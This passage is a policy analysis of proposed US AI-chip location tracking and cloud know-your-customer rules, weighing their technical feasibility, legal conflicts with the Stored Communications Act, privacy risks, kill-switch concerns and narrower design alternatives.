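The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

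Foster's account is weak evidence on its own because it is one side's memory of a private conversation, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It adds that a location check would need little technical change because chips already send out data on their temperature and power use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the methods for showing where a chip has been shipped "mature".

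The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Nvidia's engineers may well be able to make a chip answer a ping. It is harder to do this reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips in other companies' data centres, some of whose owners may be hostile, and prototypes do not show that it will work. The trade associations have the stronger argument on this point. But they also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, and the Action Fund is right that this is circular, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. CSET's testing period would be a reasonable solution.

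The bill's text also weakens the industry's objection. Commerce could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and a company might satisfy the requirement with audits alone. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could put in place in about a year, roughly the time the bill allows. A stronger objection would be that the bill gives Commerce so much discretion that companies can't tell what they will have to build.

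Nvidia has released its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Using it was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement came as Jensen Huang prepared to answer questions in Congress about Nvidia chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

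This makes it hard to argue that software can't check chips' locations, but it doesn't show that the checks are secure. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their own products for BIS audits, so the checks' security depends largely on how well the tool resists a dishonest customer. The company says the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing.

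### What would tracking have caught?

If Commerce had required pings at the time of the alleged Super Micro scheme, the replica servers would have failed them, because copying a chip's serial number doesn't copy its secret key. The real chips, once in China, would have replied too slowly or not at all. Either result could have prompted questions within weeks.

The pings would have been useful mainly for stopping later orders, since they would not have brought the first chips back. In this case, the buyer placed orders over two years. Small smugglers who make one sale and disappear would be harder to stop this way, because they might have closed the shell company by the time anyone investigated.

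American authorities have already tried a more direct method, hiding trackers in shipments. Reuters revealed this in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge. According to its report, as quoted by Reason, the authorities chose shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A hidden tracker can provide good evidence about a particular route, and the smuggler may not know to look for it. But officials have to suspect the shipment beforehand, and the tracker stays with the equipment or packaging it is attached to, which may be separated from the chips. Pings could cover every new chip, including those nobody suspects, but smugglers would know about them and could prepare.

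Tracking would also miss chips that reached China before the requirement took effect. Newer chips could keep working there without answering pings, because the drafts did not require a way to switch them off. Foster says he plans a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, operators would need a licence for advanced chips, and a chip could connect only after that licence was checked.

The bill does not require "real-time" tracking, which an early critique in Tech Policy Press, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued was not feasible at scale. The article's stronger objection is that officials can't tell from a chip's location who is using it or why. A chip in Singapore would send the same signals whether it was serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. If a Malaysian company rented its 2,000 H100s to a Chinese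 firm without a licence, every chip could pass its location check.

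## Do these measures threaten privacy and civil liberties?

Officials would have to find out who the data centre's customers are to discover that rental, and customer records are more sensitive than a chip's location. The most serious legal objection to collecting them came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit. It supported the 2024 cloud proposal's aim of stopping foreign hackers, but warned Commerce that one part would force cloud companies to break federal law.

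### Could Commerce demand reports on customers?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when service providers may give customer records to the government. CDT's argument has four steps:

1. The Act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network.
2. The proposal defined IaaS in very similar words, so most of the providers it covered would also fall under the Act.
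3. The Act forbids those companies to give the government a customer's name, address or payment details without a subpoena, court order or warrant, apart from narrow exceptions such as consent and emergencies.
4. The proposal would have made them send Commerce those same details, with no subpoena, when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks.

A regulation cannot override a statute, so on this argument Commerce had no power to require the reports. A provider that learned of a training run would have had 15 days to choose between violating the statute and violating the regulation.

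Salgado and Litt (2024) had made the same case six days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. CDT cites their article, so this is one argument made twice, but their careers give it some extra weight. Robert Litt was the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Richard Salgado prosecuted computer crime, then spent 13 years as Google's director of law enforcement and information security.

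Commerce's best defence is the law it relied on, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law gives the president wide economic powers in a declared emergency, including the power to require reports on the transactions it covers. Salgado and Litt answer that a later, specific statute normally prevails over an earlier, general one, and that Congress could have made an exception for presidential emergencies but did not. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress did add an exception for cases of imminent death or serious injury, but renting servers to a foreigner falls far short of that.

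The argument looks strong, though Commerce might have had legal grounds to require some of the reports. Providers could write consent to disclosure into their contracts with foreign customers. CDT says the consent exception does not apply but does not explain why, and a court might reject consent that the government had in effect made compulsory. The Act also covers only services offered to the public, so a company that builds a cluster for a single tenant may fall outside it. The Act probably protects foreign customers too, since a federal appeals court held in Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft (2011) that it protects foreigners' emails stored in the United States.

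Salgado and Litt found no mention of the conflict in the proposal. Commerce would normally have answered the objection in a final rule, but it never issued one.

CDT accepts that the Stored Communications Act would not stop Commerce from ordering identity checks and record-keeping. Investigators could then obtain records case by case with a subpoena, or perhaps a court order for IP addresses. The conflict over AI reports has been dormant since Trump revoked Biden's order, but it would return if Commerce revived the reports. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) describes the Act's rules on customers' stored files as "frozen in time", and only Congress can add an exception. The 2026 remote access rule probably avoids most of the problem because it works through licence applications. For example, a Chinese company that wants to rent 2,000 chips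 can agree to let the data centre name it.

CDT also thought the reporting duty was far too broad. The proposal's definition included models that could help with disinformation or with tricking people into revealing secrets, which describes almost any system that writes text. BIS left the technical threshold for later, and that threshold could have narrowed the definition a great deal. Under the interim threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order, very few customers would have qualified.

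The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argues that reporting customers without a judge's order or any suspicion of crime violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. This argument is harder to win because the Supreme Court held in United States v. Miller (1976) that bank customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the records their bank keeps. The Court narrowed that principle for phone location histories in 2018, so detailed login records might get more protection than names and card numbers. Critics don't need to win the constitutional argument if the Stored Communications Act already forbids the reports.

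### Would Americans have to show their passports?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal was inconsistent about whether cloud providers would have to verify the identity of American customers. The bureau wrote in its explanation that they would not, but the regulation itself would have required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, and exempted the account only once the provider had established that the claim was true.

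CDT concluded that providers would in practice demand documents. It argued that a driver's licence would not be enough because foreign visitors can get one. That would leave a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, and many providers would keep copies in case of an audit.

This is probably too pessimistic. Providers could have checked customers without documents, and the proposal took its definition of a "United States person" from Trump's 2021 order, which also includes anyone located in the United States. Someone living in Ohio might have passed with an American address and bank card. But BIS never said what evidence would be enough, and a company that risks penalties for asking too little will tend to ask for more than it needs. Americans abroad would have had the most trouble, including the journalists and business travellers CDT was worried about. CDT asked for a list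 of acceptable evidence and a duty to destroy the documents promptly after the check, which would have dealt with most of the problem. BIS had already invited comments on whether to require secure deletion for accounts that only Americans used.

The Consumer Choice Center predicted that most Americans would abandon domestic cloud services. It offered no evidence, and the prediction seems unlikely, since providers had already told BIS that they normally collect an email address and a payment method.

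### Stolen records and lost anonymity

The proposal would have put foreign customers' privacy at greater risk. Providers would have stored their names, addresses, payment details and telephone numbers, along with the IP address, date and time of each login used to confirm who controlled the account. CDT pointed out that this data would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to stop.

BIS did include some protections. It left out national identification numbers and would have required providers to secure the records, for example with encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed it. A provider could also have kept a description of an identity document instead of a copy, which would give a thief much less to use. These precautions are sensible, but every extra company that holds the records is another place to steal them from, and small resellers are unlikely to protect them as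 well as Amazon or Microsoft would.

The two-year retention period starts only when the customer closes the account or last uses it. Someone who logged in regularly for ten years could leave a ten-year history of IP addresses, which the provider would have to keep until year twelve. Those addresses show roughly where the person was at each login. For a dissident who runs a website on an American server, that history could be more dangerous than a stolen card number.

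CDT argued that keeping so much data conflicts with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. BIS had already responded to similar concerns by saying that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, which it did not name. The most likely exemption is the GDPR's provision for data that a company must keep by law, but this applies only to obligations under EU or member-state law. A provider could argue instead that it has a legitimate interest in obeying American rules and preventing abuse of its servers. That argument might justify keeping names and payment records, but keeping ten years of login records for a customer who is not suspected of anything would be harder to justify.

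The loss of anonymity is harder to fix, since the purpose of the checks is to identify people. The Consumer Choice Center mentions people who rent servers to store private documents or to run their own virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Most of them pay by card, so few are completely anonymous now, but a journalist's source has good reason to avoid giving a legal name and home address as well. The exemption for providers with good abuse-detection programmes would have spared some customers the identity check. The Consumer Choice Center objected to the exemption too, because a provider seeking it would have been expected to cooperate voluntarily with investigators and give them forensic information. Its customers might have kept their names private while investigators learned more about what they did on the servers.

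### What does a location signal reveal?

Both groups commented on cloud accounts a year before the Chip Security Act existed, and most of their objections do not apply to chips. A data centre's chips belong to a company, and a ping contains a random number and a signature but none of the customer's files, prompts or model.

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that ping-based checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". It gives no argument for this, but a good one is that a ping carries little information. The page also notes that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, and that sites with no internet connection could use audits. But Commerce would decide which methods to allow, so a data centre could not count on being able to choose between pings and audits. Audits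 would also reveal far more than pings, because an inspector would walk through the building, while a ping is only used to measure a delay.

Pings reveal more when someone collects them over time. Combined with a register of which chip belongs where, they could show how large a company's cluster is, when it expands and when it shuts down. Competitors would want that information, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know which sites serve a government. This is the strongest form of the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer's warning in Tech Policy Press that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations". But inspectors would also need a register of sites, so the risk comes mainly from keeping track of the chips, whatever the method.

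Hoefer's preferred alternative would be worse for privacy. He wants the government to watch who acquires advanced chips and how they use them, with "more robust cloud infrastructure monitoring". That may well catch more illegal rentals, but it would involve examining customers and their work.

Nvidia's own software also collects more than a ping would. Its Fleet Intelligence tool sends data from each server to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The data include how heavily customers use their chips and whether their software settings match. TechSpot reports that the tool also tracks power use. Someone with those records could probably tell when a large training run started and ended. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so outsiders can check what it collects, but not what happens to the data afterwards. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it runs its own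 cloud service. CSET recommends that an independent body operate the ping servers, which would reduce this kind of conflict.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, attacks proposals to build remote controls into chips. It mainly argues that hackers could find and use any control meant for the government. The chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so anyone who misused an off switch could do serious harm.

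The post compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 National Security Agency project. Clipper encrypted communications but gave the government a way to get the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people trusted it less because the government could get access.

The comparison with Clipper fits a kill switch well, but it fits a ping poorly because Clipper was supposed to let officials read private messages, and a ping only lets them check a signature. With standard public-key cryptography, the server needs only public keys to check signatures, so a thief who copied its keys could not impersonate the chips or read anything on them. Some risk remains because any new code that answers outside messages may contain a bug. Operators could limit that risk by passing pings through a separate machine instead of connecting the chips directly to the internet.

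The March version of the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. Representative Foster's planned bill comes much closer to the kill switch Nvidia fears. If a chip can connect only after its operator's licence is checked, whoever runs the licence system can block the chip by refusing approval. An attack on that system, or a simple mistake, could interrupt honest customers' work across many data centres at once.

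Nvidia also had a commercial reason to publish the post. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions, and that the post appeared in both English and Chinese. Nvidia denied the accusation. An American tracking law would make such denials harder to believe, even if the signals were harmless, because Beijing was complaining partly about chips that report to American-approved servers.

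Supporters reply that location checks would let the US government approve more exports, so foreign buyers would gain overall. One seller's comments lend this some support. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He was more worried that the new licence rules would end up "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

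### Would the monitoring spread?

Critics fear that checks aimed at Chinese firms and hackers will eventually apply to everyone. The Consumer Choice Center compares the cloud proposal to the information banks collect, and the history of banking gives the fear some basis. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 began with records and reports of large cash transactions. Banks later had to report suspicious activity, and the Patriot Act, passed to fight terrorism, added identity checks for ordinary customers. A 2016 rule extended the checks to people who own at least 25% of a company, a test much like the one in the cloud proposal.

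Some of the growth in reporting happened without a new law. The threshold for reporting cash transactions stayed at $10,000 for more than fifty years while prices rose roughly eightfold, so the duty gradually extended to sums worth much less in real terms. A fixed compute threshold would similarly be reached with fewer chips as they improved. The 2026 remote access rule starts at about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If chip performance doubled every two years, after eight years about 21 new chips would reach the same limit, and they would fit in fewer than three standard servers.

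The government has sometimes narrowed banking rules, too. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to tell it who owns them, a requirement Congress had created four years earlier.

The cloud and chip measures have already expanded in some ways. The cloud checks were first aimed at hackers, and Biden's order extended them to AI developers. The 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to five countries even if no Chinese firm will use them, though it exempts companies headquartered in America. BIS justifies the requirement by the risk of diversion. In its August 2025 post, Nvidia defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as quite different from backdoors. Its Fleet Intelligence began as optional, user-controlled software, but Nvidia has since decided to make it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

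Laws unrelated to chips also put pressure on cloud companies to identify their customers. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a Columbia Law Review article, warns that the CLOUD Act of 2018, a law on government access to data held by cloud companies, encourages know-your-customer checks that could reduce privacy.

The banking comparison is much more worrying for cloud accounts than for chip tracking. Millions of people use cloud services, as they use banks, and a general identity check would affect them directly. Hardly any individuals own a data-centre AI chip, and a location check on one reveals little about any person. That would change if Congress extended tracking to the cheaper chips in home computers, and people would have good reason to oppose that.

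### Narrower designs

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers apply know-your-customer checks above a compute threshold, set to cover frontier AI development but exempt other developers. This would protect nearly everyone CDT was worried about. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the 760 H100s that reach the 2026 rule's limit would cost about $1.1 million a month, far more than a dissident would need to spend to run a website. The government would have to raise the threshold as chips improved, or it would eventually cover ordinary users, as the banks' $10,000 threshold has.

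A high threshold also has drawbacks. A developer could stay below it by dividing its work between several providers or opening accounts under different names, and providers would need some way to link those accounts. The threshold would do almost nothing to stop hackers, though Commerce could deal with them separately through the abuse-detection programmes in its proposed exemption.

Reports on large training runs could also be narrower. A provider could withhold the customer's name and tell Commerce only that a run above the threshold had taken place. If officials had grounds to investigate, they could subpoena the name. This fits the Stored Communications Act much better than the 2024 proposal did, though a court might still decide that an anonymous report discloses information about a customer.

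For chips, the independent body that CSET recommends could hold the register and tell BIS only about the chips that fail a check. BIS does not need a running record of every data centre's equipment to investigate a missing shipment. Congress could also change the bill to forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch, since the bill says only that Commerce does not have to require one.
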